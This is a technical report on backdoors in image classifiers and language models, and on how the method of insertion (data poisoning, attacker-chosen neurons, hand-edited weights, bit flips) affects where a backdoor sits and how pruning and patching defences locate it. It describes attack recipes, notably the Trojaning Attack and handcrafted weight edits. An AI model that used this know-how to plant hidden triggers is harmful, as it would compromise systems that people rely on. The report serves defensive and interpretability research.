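# How the way a backdoor is inserted shapes how localized it is

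## What a backdoor is and what it means to locate one

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a neural network and that appears when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in an image or a phrase in a text. Some researchers call it a trojan. On inputs without the trigger, the network performs about as well as an ordinary one, so a user who tests it on ordinary examples notices nothing wrong. Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works, and an attacker wants both to be high. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), defines the attack success rate as the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

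In the best-known image example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on photographs of American roads. They added copies of some stop-sign photographs to the training data, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign and the label "speed limit". The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on the original photographs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

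*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its makers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training that makes the model continue in French when an English passage ends with three Latin words. The switch happens 98.9% of the time. The order of the three words matters little, except that complete reversal lowers the success rate to 69.8%. Shuffling the nine fragments that make up the words is far more damaging, and only 12% of the shuffled prompts still favour French. The model must therefore first assemble the fragments into words. Kulumba and colleagues point out that every backdoor of this kind has to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the network and change the output. Different parts of the model can do these jobs, which is one reason why "where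 is the backdoor?" can have more than one correct answer.

### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds constants called biases and applies a simple non-linear function φ. For layer *i* this is a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i), where a_i is the list of the layer's outputs. Each output is the activation of one neuron. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network makes few errors on its training examples. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

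Image networks usually group their neurons into channels. The neurons in a channel share one small set of weights, called a filter, and each neuron applies it to a different patch of the image, so the channel in effect detects one pattern wherever it occurs. The network that Gu and colleagues used for handwritten digits has 16 channels in its first layer and 32 in its second.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). At each token's position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Gaperon-8B has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per position. Each layer adds to the stream twice. First, its 32 attention heads bring information forward from earlier positions. Then an MLP block, a small neural network, transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the stream at the final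 position to score every possible next token. Because only attention heads move information between positions, a trigger earlier in the text can affect the next token only if they carry its effect to the final position.

### Routes of insertion

An attacker who could design the whole network could easily insert a backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe a design in which one network does the ordinary work, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer switches to the attacker's output when the second network detects it. This backdoor could be located from the design alone, without an experiment. Gu and colleagues ruled the design out because the customer usually specifies the network's architecture. Instead, they poisoned the training data so that training would produce weights that do the same job within the given architecture. Later attacks have added a separate detector or set the weights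 directly.

| Route | What the attacker fixes in advance | What decides the location |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Examples with the trigger and their labels | Training |
| Training with attacker-chosen neurons | The neurons that the trigger must drive, or the parts that training may change | The attacker picks the region, training settles the rest |
| Hand-edited weights | The weights and their new values | The attacker, though unchanged parts may do some of the work |
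| Added module | A separate detector and the point where it joins the network | The attacker |
| Replaced subnetwork | The neurons or channels to overwrite | The attacker |
| Model editing | The layers to edit, the trigger and the new output | The attacker picks the layers, an algorithm computes the change |

Attackers have the least control over where a backdoor sits in a network when they insert it by poisoning data, because they never access the network's internals and so cannot choose a location. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by what the attacker tampers with (data, model, software library, neurons or hardware) and describes data-driven attacks as treating the network as a black box.

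The attack in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024) is at the other extreme and needs neither training nor data. The attacker selects one neuron in every layer except the output layer and changes those neurons' parameters so that they form a path that responds to the trigger and rarely to anything else. An analyst who later found that this backdoor occupies one neuron per layer would be rediscovering a choice the attacker made.

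Training with attacker-chosen neurons is harder to judge because both the attacker and the training process influence where the backdoor ends up. Li and colleagues describe an early attack that fits the trigger to neurons already important in the network, so that it drives them to their highest values. Researchers can also restrict training to study backdoors. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports experiments that freeze some modules of a language model while the rest learn from poisoned data, then compare the quality of the resulting backdoors. Freezing shows which modules can learn a backdoor when others cannot, but not which ones would have learned it in unrestricted training. According to the paper, the constraint is likely to produce different mechanisms.

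Model editing, the last row, means computing a small weight change that makes a language model give a new output for a chosen input. An algorithm calculates the change, but only for layers that someone chose beforehand.

### Four meanings of "localized"

Researchers who call a backdoor localized may mean that the attacker changed few weights. The insertion site is the set of weights or parts that the attacker changed or added, and it can be very small. One attack in Li and colleagues' survey flips 84 of the 88 million bits that store an image classifier's weights. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, an attack that changes a single bit of a single weight and reaches an average success rate of 99.6%, while lowering clean accuracy by an average of 0.06%. The number of flipped bits measures the size of the edit, not how much of the network takes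 part when the trigger appears.

A second meaning is necessity, where removing or replacing a few parts stops the backdoor. Those parts make up its functional location, though the model may also use them for other things. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues removed about 95% of the trigger's effect by replacing the activations at the final position, in any one of the layers they tested, with activations produced from ordinary words. But every next-token prediction passes through that position, and the replacement sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found a similar overlap among attention heads. They compared the ten heads that matter most for the trigger with the ten that matter most for the output language in text without a trigger. Across models of three sizes, the lists shared three to six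 heads, giving a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads on either list) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

Sufficiency, the converse property, means that a few parts are enough to produce the behaviour. *UNICORN* (2023) comes close to testing this in an image classifier with a learned backdoor. It divides the activations at an internal layer into those belonging to the backdoor and the rest, then keeps the backdoor activations and disturbs the others with values from 100 ordinary images. The classifier still produces the attacker's output 95.32% of the time. The kept activations are thus enough for the later layers to produce that output, but the earlier layers are still needed to compute them, and the success rate alone does not show how many activations are required.

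Finally, the trigger may be readable from activations at only a few places. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoored version of BERT, an older language model. In the top 1% of its attention heads, ranked by how strongly they concentrate on particular tokens, the trigger receives much more attention than other tokens do. Models without a backdoor show no such difference. These heads are therefore useful for detection, but a head can respond strongly to a trigger without contributing to the attacker's output. Activations can also contribute to that output even when a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, does not detect it. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to predict from a layer's activations whether the text is French or English. Through much of the second half of the network, the probes classified text with the trigger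 as English, yet replacing those same activations stopped the switch to French.

### Ablation and activation patching

Testing necessity and sufficiency requires intervening on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching off a part of the network to see what stops working. This can be done by setting the part's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. For a backdoor, the natural choice is the average over inputs without the trigger, which *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* uses in its experiments. Both methods disrupt everything the part does, including functions unrelated to the trigger.

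Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ only in the trigger, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the second run's behaviour changes to match the first's. To keep the inputs similar, Lasnier and colleagues built ten fake Latin triggers for each target language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one, so that the difference between runs would reflect the trigger and not the presence of Latin.

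The direction of copying determines what the test shows. Copying from the run with the trigger into the run without it tests sufficiency, because it asks whether this one value can restore the attacker's output. Copying the other way tests necessity. Kulumba and colleagues measure the result on a continuous scale. If D is the average score of French tokens minus that of English tokens, then

recovery = 100 × (D_patched − D_without) / (D_with − D_without),

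where "with" and "without" refer to the unpatched runs. A recovery of 100% means that the copied value brought back the whole effect.

The two directions can give different results, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with a toy circuit. Suppose unit C fires only when units A and B both fire. Removing either A or B breaks the behaviour, but copying A alone into the run without the trigger does nothing because B is still inactive. If C instead fires when either A or B does, copying in either one restores the behaviour, but removing one changes nothing because the other suffices. Real language models contain arrangements of this second sort. Some attention heads act as backups that become active when another head fails, so an important head can look unimportant when it is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss.

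Copying the output of the last MLP block in Gaperon-8B recovers about 62% of the trigger's effect, while no single head in the early layers recovers more than about 3%. The copied output comes from a run in which all the earlier layers had already processed the three Latin words. It therefore includes the results of their processing, so the high recovery doesn't establish that the last MLP block detects the trigger.

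Results also depend on how the experimenter removes the trigger from the comparison run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the method or the measure can lead to different interpretations. In Kulumba and colleagues' experiments, recovery at layer 3 was 1% when they replaced the trigger with random noise and 47% when they replaced it with common English words. With the noise, the model often produced only repeated characters and scraps of code. From layer 7 onwards the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points, so the choice of replacement affects conclusions about where the signal first forms.

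### An example with 100 units

A simple example shows how much the meanings of "locating a backdoor" can differ. Suppose a trigger adds 10 points to the target class's score through a layer of 100 units, and the attack succeeds as long as at least 5 of those points remain.

If one unit carries all 10, removing it ends the attack and removing the other 99 makes no difference. That unit is necessary and sufficient for the attack, so any reasonable test will find it.

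If each unit carries 0.1, then 10 − 0.1k points remain after k units are removed. Removing 50 units leaves 5 points and the attack still works, so stopping it requires removing 51. Any 50 units are sufficient, and no single unit is necessary. An experimenter who removes each unit on its own and records only whether the attack succeeds will find that none of them matters. Recording the score instead would show a drop from 10 to 9.9 each time. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against pass-or-fail measures in exploratory work for this reason, and they add that such measures can also make one contributor among many look decisive. Here, once 50 units are gone, removing the next one stops the attack, so that unit appears to hold the entire backdoor even though it carries only 0.1.

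In an intermediate case, two units carry 5 points each. Either one alone is enough for the backdoor to work, so removing units one at a time again finds nothing, even though the backdoor occupies only two units.

An attacker could instead leave all 100 units as ordinary training made them and change one weight, so that an existing unit adds 10 points to the target class whenever the trigger activates it. The insertion site is that single weight, and restoring its old value ends the attack. But the unit's response depends on all the layers before it, so damaging those layers can also stop the backdoor, and inspecting the changed weight won't explain how the network detects the trigger. OneFlip is an attack of this kind, in which Li, Meng and colleagues choose the weight first and then fit a trigger that amplifies the signal arriving at it.

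Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) give an even clearer example in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*. They changed only the last weight matrix of a face-recognition network, using a few images of the people they targeted and no further training. The altered network classified photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time, and in most of their experiments its accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05%. The trigger is a face, and the network still relies on its unchanged earlier layers to distinguish that face from others in any pose or lighting. The backdoor's computation therefore involves more than the last layer, even though the edit was confined to it.

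Training on poisoned data might have concentrated all 10 points in the single unit, or an attacker might have wired the unit by hand, and ablation would give the same result either way. If training did it, the result is evidence about how networks learn backdoors. If an attacker did it, the result can still be used to check a localization method (a procedure for identifying the parts responsible) against a known answer, but it isn't evidence about where training would have put the backdoor. For the rest of this report, the question about any backdoor found in a few parts of a network is whether training or the attacker put it there.

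## BadNets: where a backdoor learned from poisoned images ends up

BadNets, the attack behind the traffic-sign example above, is the usual baseline for learned backdoors. Gu and colleagues inserted the backdoor by poisoning the training data, so they did not choose which neurons would carry it. An attacker can still indirectly influence where the backdoor forms through the choice of trigger and labels.

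Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network had two convolutional layers (layers whose neurons form channels) and two fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from the whole layer before it. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They poisoned the training images in the same way as the road signs. In the all-to-all version, each digit with the trigger gets the label of the next digit, so the network has to recognize both the digit and the trigger. The finished network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the trigger. It misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

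### What Gu and colleagues saw inside the networks

Gu and colleagues plotted the filters in the first layer of the digit network. For each of the two triggers, some filters appeared to detect only that trigger. Plots alone can't show whether the backdoor would fail without those filters.

BadNets found no such filters in the traffic-sign detector. It attributes this to the fact that road signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, whereas the bright pixel on a digit never moves. The detector may therefore recognise the sticker gradually over several layers, the way image networks generally combine edges and patches of colour into larger shapes.

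BadNets trained a sign detector to give signs with the trigger a random wrong label. It then compared average activations in the detector's last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, on clean images and on images with the trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not change the other neurons' activations.

Gu and colleagues then tried to strengthen the backdoor by amplifying these neurons. They adapted the American detector to Swedish signs by keeping its convolutional layers and retraining the fully connected ones on clean images. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When they multiplied the weights feeding the three groups by 20 before the transfer, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger. With a factor of 100, it fell to 59.4% and 30.8%. The neurons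 therefore contribute to the backdoor. The loss of clean accuracy suggests that, once amplified, they also affect ordinary images. Amplifying them can't show whether other neurons would keep the backdoor working without them.

### Four ways to rank suspicious neurons

Pruning, which means permanently removing neurons or whole channels, tests that directly. It is a popular defence because it takes much less compute than training a new network. Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, they need another way to rank what to remove first, and any such ranking is also a localization method.

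*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumed that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer, and removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. In the full method, the defender then fine-tunes the pruned network by training it briefly on clean data.

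In poisoned networks for recognizing faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, pruning first removed channels that were inactive on all inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed channels that only the trigger activated, and attack success dropped sharply after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were gone, depending on the network. Stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4% cut attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. The share of channels removed is a poor measure of the backdoor's size here, because many of them were inactive from the start.

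Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reconstruct the trigger first. For each class t, they search for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern overwrites. An image x then becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

and the search minimizes ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|. Here f(x′) is the network's output, ℓ measures how far that output is from class t, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. Wang and colleagues then compare each neuron's average activation on clean images with its average on images carrying the reconstructed trigger, and remove the neurons with the largest difference first.

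When Wang and colleagues kept the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer and set the rest to zero, the attack still worked. Yet stopping the attack on a traffic-sign network required removing close to 30% of that layer, which lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. They attribute the gap to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still produce the attack when the top 1% are removed. The first test is also easy to pass, because setting 99% of the neurons to zero removes most of the evidence for the correct class and leaves the remaining neurons little to outweigh.

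The same backdoor can look scattered or compact depending on which layer is pruned. In a face-recognition network whose second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, pruning that layer lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer instead brought attack success below 1% in all four BadNets models and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

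Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, rank neurons by how fragile they make the network. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and search for the combination of values that causes the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger. Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron is normally inactive on clean images, but a suitable change to its weights can activate it anyway.

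To decide what to prune, they give each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and minimize

α·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b),

where w and b are the weights and biases, L is the loss (a measure of error) on clean images, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by its own factor, and the maximum is over the allowed δ and ξ. The first term preserves clean accuracy and the second penalizes fragility. They remove every neuron whose mask value ends below 0.2.

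The main tests used ResNet-18, an image classifier with 4,810 neurons by the paper's count, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 500 clean images, the defense had to remove about 5% of the neurons. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 1.47 points across six attacks. For BadNets it fell by 3.53 points, while attack success dropped from 99.97% to 0.45%.

The number of neurons removed also depends on how well the method ranks them. Against Blended, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, the method removed 233 neurons with its standard settings and left attack success at 0.46%. With a longer search for damaging weight changes, it removed 296 neurons but left attack success at 31.34%. Wu and Wang think the longer search made too many neurons look suspicious, so the method could no longer pick out the ones responsible.

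Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use no images at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A small trigger has to cause a large change somewhere, so they expected backdoor channels to have high constants. For channel k in layer l, the constant is at most

‖w_k^(l)‖ · σ(W^(1)) · σ(W^(2)) · … · σ(W^(l−1)),

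where ‖w_k^(l)‖ is the size of the channel's own weights and σ(W^(i)) is the most that layer i's weights can stretch any input. The factors for earlier layers are the same for every channel in layer l, so ranking channels within a layer requires only the first factor. In practice, Zheng and colleagues arrange each channel's weights as a matrix and calculate how far that matrix can stretch an input. They remove a channel if the result exceeds the layer's average by more than u standard deviations, with u = 3 on CIFAR-10.

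This rule can remove at most 1/(1 + u²) of a layer's channels, or 10% for u = 3, because no larger share can lie that far above the average in any distribution. Over seven attacks, average attack success fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 points. For BadNets with a single target class, attack success fell from 100% to 1.38%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.40 points. Zheng and colleagues also measured how much the trigger changed each channel's activation in a BadNets model. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these had unusually high bounds. This is fairly direct evidence that training can concentrate the response to a trigger, since no attacker had selected those channels.

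| Method | Neurons removed first | Share removed | Cost in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning (pruning step) | Least active on clean images | 68–82% of the last convolutional layer before success dropped | Little at that point; the defender stops after a loss of more than 4% |
| Neural Cleanse, second-to-last layer | Largest activation difference with the reconstructed trigger | 10–30% in most BadNets models | 5.06 points on traffic signs, about 16 in the worst case |
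| Neural Cleanse, last convolutional layer | Same | At most 8% | Under 0.8 points |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Most sensitive to changes in their weights | About 5% of the whole network | 1.47 points on average |
| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | Highest bound on sensitivity to the input | At most 10% of any layer, because of the cut-off | 0.67 points on average |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because some refer to one layer and others to the whole network, and the researchers used different data and architectures. Still, the results consistently show that a defender can often stop a learned backdoor by removing a small part of an image network.

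### Neurons that also do ordinary work

Fine-Pruning depends on the backdoor and ordinary recognition using different neurons, but Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that the two can share neurons. In a variant of the attack, they trained a reduced network on the poisoned data and then restored the missing neurons in an inactive state. Before any pruning, clean accuracy was the same as with ordinary poisoning, and attack success was also the same for faces and speech. But clean inputs and inputs with the trigger now activated the same neurons, about 3% of the last convolutional layer in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network. In the face network, pruning did not weaken the backdoor until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%.

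The result shows that the same task can be solved with separate neurons or with shared ones. It doesn't show which solution ordinary training tends to produce, because the attacker in this variant controlled the training procedure. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg suggest that a trigger might use shared neurons by suppressing those that clean images activate, or by activating them more strongly than clean images do.

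Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, found signs of sharing in networks where no attacker had selected the neurons. They made backdoored classifiers unlearn, which means running training in reverse so that errors increase. Clean unlearning uses only images without the trigger and ends when the network classifies them poorly, for example with 10% accuracy. Poison unlearning uses only images with the trigger and ends when the attack mostly fails. For each neuron k, they added up the changes in its weights,

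NWC_k = Σ_i |θ_ki(after) − θ_ki(before)|,

where θ_ki is the neuron's i-th weight. They compared the two sets of totals in the last convolutional layer, using models with four different attacks, including BadNets. The neurons that changed most during clean unlearning also tended to change most during poison unlearning.

The formula discards the direction of each change, so the correlation doesn't show that these neurons serve the backdoor and ordinary recognition equally. Lin and colleagues found that poison unlearning lowered the neurons' activations in response to the trigger, whereas clean unlearning raised them. Activations on clean images changed only slightly in both cases. They infer that strong trigger responses are the easiest thing to modify, and that raising them obscures the activity needed for ordinary recognition. The correlation therefore helps a defender find backdoor neurons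 without knowing the trigger, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary recognition depends on those neurons. Lin and colleagues still think it depends on them to some extent, so their defence resets only the most-changed weights within the highest-ranked neurons.

Fine-Pruning also did badly in their tests. On CIFAR-10, it left attack success at 57.13% for BadNets and 99.26% for Blended. Wu and Wang got 5.34% and 65.39% on the same dataset, and Zheng and colleagues reported 2.97% and 3.24%. All three groups used versions of ResNet-18, but they trained their own backdoored models and gave the defender different amounts of clean data. The backdoors may have formed in different places, or the defence may have been less well tuned in some tests, and success rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

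### The Trojaning Attack: the attacker picks the neurons

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) start with an existing network and, before designing the trigger, choose one or a few neurons in an internal layer that respond easily to a particular region of the image. They adjust the pixels in that region to activate those neurons as strongly as possible, and the resulting pattern becomes the trigger. They then retrain only the layers between those neurons and the output, so that strong activation of the neurons produces the attacker's class. On average, the altered networks made 2.35% more errors on the original test data and gave the attacker's output for 96.58% of the same inputs with the trigger added.

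Training determines only how the signal travels from the selected neurons to the output, so finding those neurons would reveal the attacker's choice. Liu, Ma and colleagues chose this design because an arbitrary logo has a small and fairly uniform effect on most neurons in an ordinary network. They found it hard to retrain a network to respond to such a weak signal without disturbing its normal behaviour. Gu and colleagues used arbitrary triggers successfully, but they could train on the original data and update every layer, so the network could learn new detectors for the trigger.

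Wang and colleagues tested their defences on two face-recognition networks that Liu, Ma and colleagues had backdoored with the Trojaning Attack and released. In the one with a square trigger, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. In the BadNets models, pruning stopped both. Pruning probably failed in the square-trigger network because the reconstruction was poor, which made the ranking used to choose neurons for pruning poor too. The reconstructed trigger activated the top-ranked neurons only about half as strongly as the real one, with averages of 8.10 and 17.11. In the BadNets traffic-sign model, the averages were much closer, at 270 and 304. The difference in pruning results therefore doesn't mean that the Trojaning Attack spreads its backdoor more widely.

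Fine-tuning on clean images for one pass through the data gave the opposite result. Attack success stayed above 93% in every BadNets model but fell to 10.91% and 0% in the two Trojaning models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojaning Attack depends on a few retuned neurons, which clean training can easily reset, whereas BadNets changes all the layers.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the insertion method. The Trojaning triggers covered 7% of the image and the BadNets triggers about 1%, and the networks had learned from different data. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models with both attacks, for longer and on less data, and found that neither was consistently easier to remove. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of BadNets to 2.16% but left their version of the Trojaning Attack at 99.99%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger and harder dataset,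 BadNets stayed at 99.26% and the Trojaning Attack fell to 3.45%. How easily clean training removes a backdoor therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many neurons carry it.

Several of the researchers who developed the Trojaning Attack later proposed Artificial Brain Stimulation, which scans networks for backdoors. It raises the activation of one neuron at a time and flags the neuron if this pushes many different inputs into the same class. The method assumes that one or a few neurons are enough to trigger a backdoor. The Trojaning Attack satisfies this assumption almost by construction, and so does LoneNeuron, an attack in which Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) add a single neuron just after the first convolutional layer's filters.

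The assumption that a few neurons suffice has some support from learned backdoors, so it doesn't rest entirely on attacks that select neurons. Wu and Wang pruned two neurons in the second layer of a small backdoored MNIST network, which cut attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the same network's fully connected layer worked less well and left attack success at 4.42% and clean accuracy at 92.48%. But the clearest case is a tiny network where the choice of layer mattered a great deal, and removing 233 neurons from ResNet-18 is not evidence that removing one would have been enough.

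### One direction instead of a few neurons

Counting neurons makes less sense in a transformer, because a feature can be spread over many of the numbers in the residual stream. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, therefore searched for a direction, a particular combination of those numbers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It adds a token called CLS, which gathers information from the patches and determines the predicted class.

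They took pairs of images that differed only in the trigger and averaged the differences between their activations at layer l:

r^l = average of (x_t^l − x^l),

where x_t^l comes from the image with the trigger and x^l from the clean one. Adding r^l to the activations of clean images tests whether the direction is sufficient, and subtracting it from those of triggered images tests whether the backdoor needs it. They ran the tests on 33 models in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time. Using one layer per model, adding the direction to all tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the attacker's class on average. Adding it only to the CLS token did so for 67.6%. Subtracting it from all tokens restored the correct class for 53.8% of triggered images.

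A permanent change to the weights gave a stronger result. If r̂ is the chosen direction scaled to length one, replacing a weight matrix W with

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

stops that matrix from writing anything along r̂. Karayalçin and colleagues made this change to the initial embedding, which turns patches into tokens, and to the output weights of every attention and MLP block. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The only failure was Blended on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The edit can't simply have prevented the model from ever choosing the target class, because that class makes up a tenth of the test images and accuracy would have fallen by much more.

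A single direction is usually enough to control these backdoors, so in that sense they are highly concentrated. But they are also spread out, because the direction can involve every number in the residual stream and the edit touches every layer. A search for a few responsible neurons might therefore find nothing.

Karayalçin and colleagues also tested each layer separately and found that the type of trigger affects location. Some attacks make faint changes across the whole image, such as WaNet, which warps it slightly, and SSBA, which hides a different pattern in each picture. With these attacks, the trigger's signal reached the CLS token in earlier layers than with fixed, visible patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues think the model can detect a faint distortion in each patch separately, whereas a fixed pattern requires different detectors for different positions. They saw a similar contrast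 in two other transformer designs. With BadNets, changing the final representation (the CLS token or, in the design without one, the average of all tokens) worked only in the last few layers, while with WaNet it began to work around the middle.

The amount of poisoned data mattered less. With SSBA, the results by layer had nearly the same shape whether 5% or 10% of the training images carried the trigger, and the signal appeared around layers 5 and 6 on all three datasets. The curves differed slightly at 1%, but some attacks at that rate succeeded only 40% to 70% of the time, so the models may not have fully learned the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues varied the rate in the same way on ResNet-18 without changing their pruning threshold. For BadNets, between 1.38% and 6.42% of attacks still worked after pruning, with the most at the middle rate of 5%. The backdoor did not become steadily easier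 or harder to remove as the poisoning rate rose, although these success rates don't measure how many channels it occupied.

### From successful pruning to claims about learning

If removing 5% of a network's neurons stops a learned backdoor, that shows the backdoor can't work without those neurons as a group, but not that training placed the backdoor in them. Some of the removed neurons may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Wu and Wang suspect this, because ordinary networks also contain neurons that are sensitive to their test. Other neurons may take part in the backdoor and still survive the pruning. For example, removing two neurons in an early layer can cut off a signal that hundreds of later neurons would otherwise have used, while leaving those later neurons in the network.

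The attacker's labels also affect the result. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning reduced BadNets' attack success rate to 2.97% when every image with the trigger had the same target class, but left it at 66.82% with all-to-all labels, where each class moves to the next. This is likely because a network with a single target only has to detect the trigger, whereas an all-to-all network must also identify the object before shifting the label. Its backdoor would therefore depend on neurons that are also needed for ordinary recognition and are active on clean images. Channel Lipschitz Pruning, which ranks neurons differently, reduced the success rates of the two versions to 1.38% and 1.06%, respectively.

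The choice of trigger also affects where the backdoor ends up. A bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark is about as simple a pattern as an image network could learn, and one filter could detect it. When such a trigger produces a compact backdoor, that is partly because the attacker set an easy task. The attacker did not choose which filter would detect the pixel, so we can still learn something about training from the backdoor's location, but only for that trigger, labelling scheme and network.

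Researchers can use BDefects4NN, a collection of models with backdoors in known neurons, to check whether the rankings find the right neurons. They have also tried fine-pruning on networks that an attacker edited by hand. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether learned backdoors are unusually compact. That would require a comparison with ordinary features, such as measuring what share of its neurons a defender must remove before a clean network stops recognizing cats. If that share were also about 5%, the pruning results would reflect how image networks store simple features in general, not something specific to backdoors.

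## Handcrafted backdoors: editing the weights of a trained image classifier

An attacker who has a trained network can insert a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without poisoning any training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this to image classifiers trained only on clean data. They didn't change the architecture or train the networks further, and they needed only 50 to 250 images to guide the edits. They also backdoored networks for the same tasks by poisoning the training data, then ran the same tests on both kinds. The comparison helps show which test results depend on where a backdoor is in the network and which depend on how it was inserted.

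### Building a path from the trigger to the target class

The method works because a single neuron can compute a simple logical rule. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a neuron with output max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is active only when both are 1, so it computes "and". A neuron with output max(0, 1 − x₁) computes "not". An attacker can chain such neurons into a test for the trigger, then connect the last one to the target class with a large weight.

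A trained network has no blank neurons in which to build a backdoor, and overwriting the ones it needs would lower clean accuracy. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for neurons the network did not need. In an ordinary classifier, some neurons respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns and have little effect on later layers. The attacker picks a few whose activations already depend slightly on the trigger and amplifies them layer by layer until they control the output.

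To find spare neurons in a fully connected layer, Hong and colleagues set each neuron's output to zero in turn. A neuron became a candidate if accuracy on a small set of images did not fall. They then ran the images through the network with and without the trigger, approximated each candidate's two sets of activations by normal distributions, and calculated

separation = 1 − overlap,

where the overlap is the area that the two distributions share. A separation of 0 means that the trigger makes no difference to the neuron, and 1 means that its activations with and without the trigger never coincide. They chose the 3% to 10% of neurons in each layer with the highest separation. In their MNIST network, whose hidden layer has 32 neurons, that amounts to between one and three. In a layer of 256 neurons, it is about 8 to 25.

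Even the best candidates have a large overlap at this point, because the network was never trained to detect the trigger. Hong and colleagues increased the weights leading into the chosen neurons until the separation reached at least 0.99, and lowered the biases so that these neurons were nearly inactive on clean images. In the last layer, they raised the weights from the chosen neurons to the target class.

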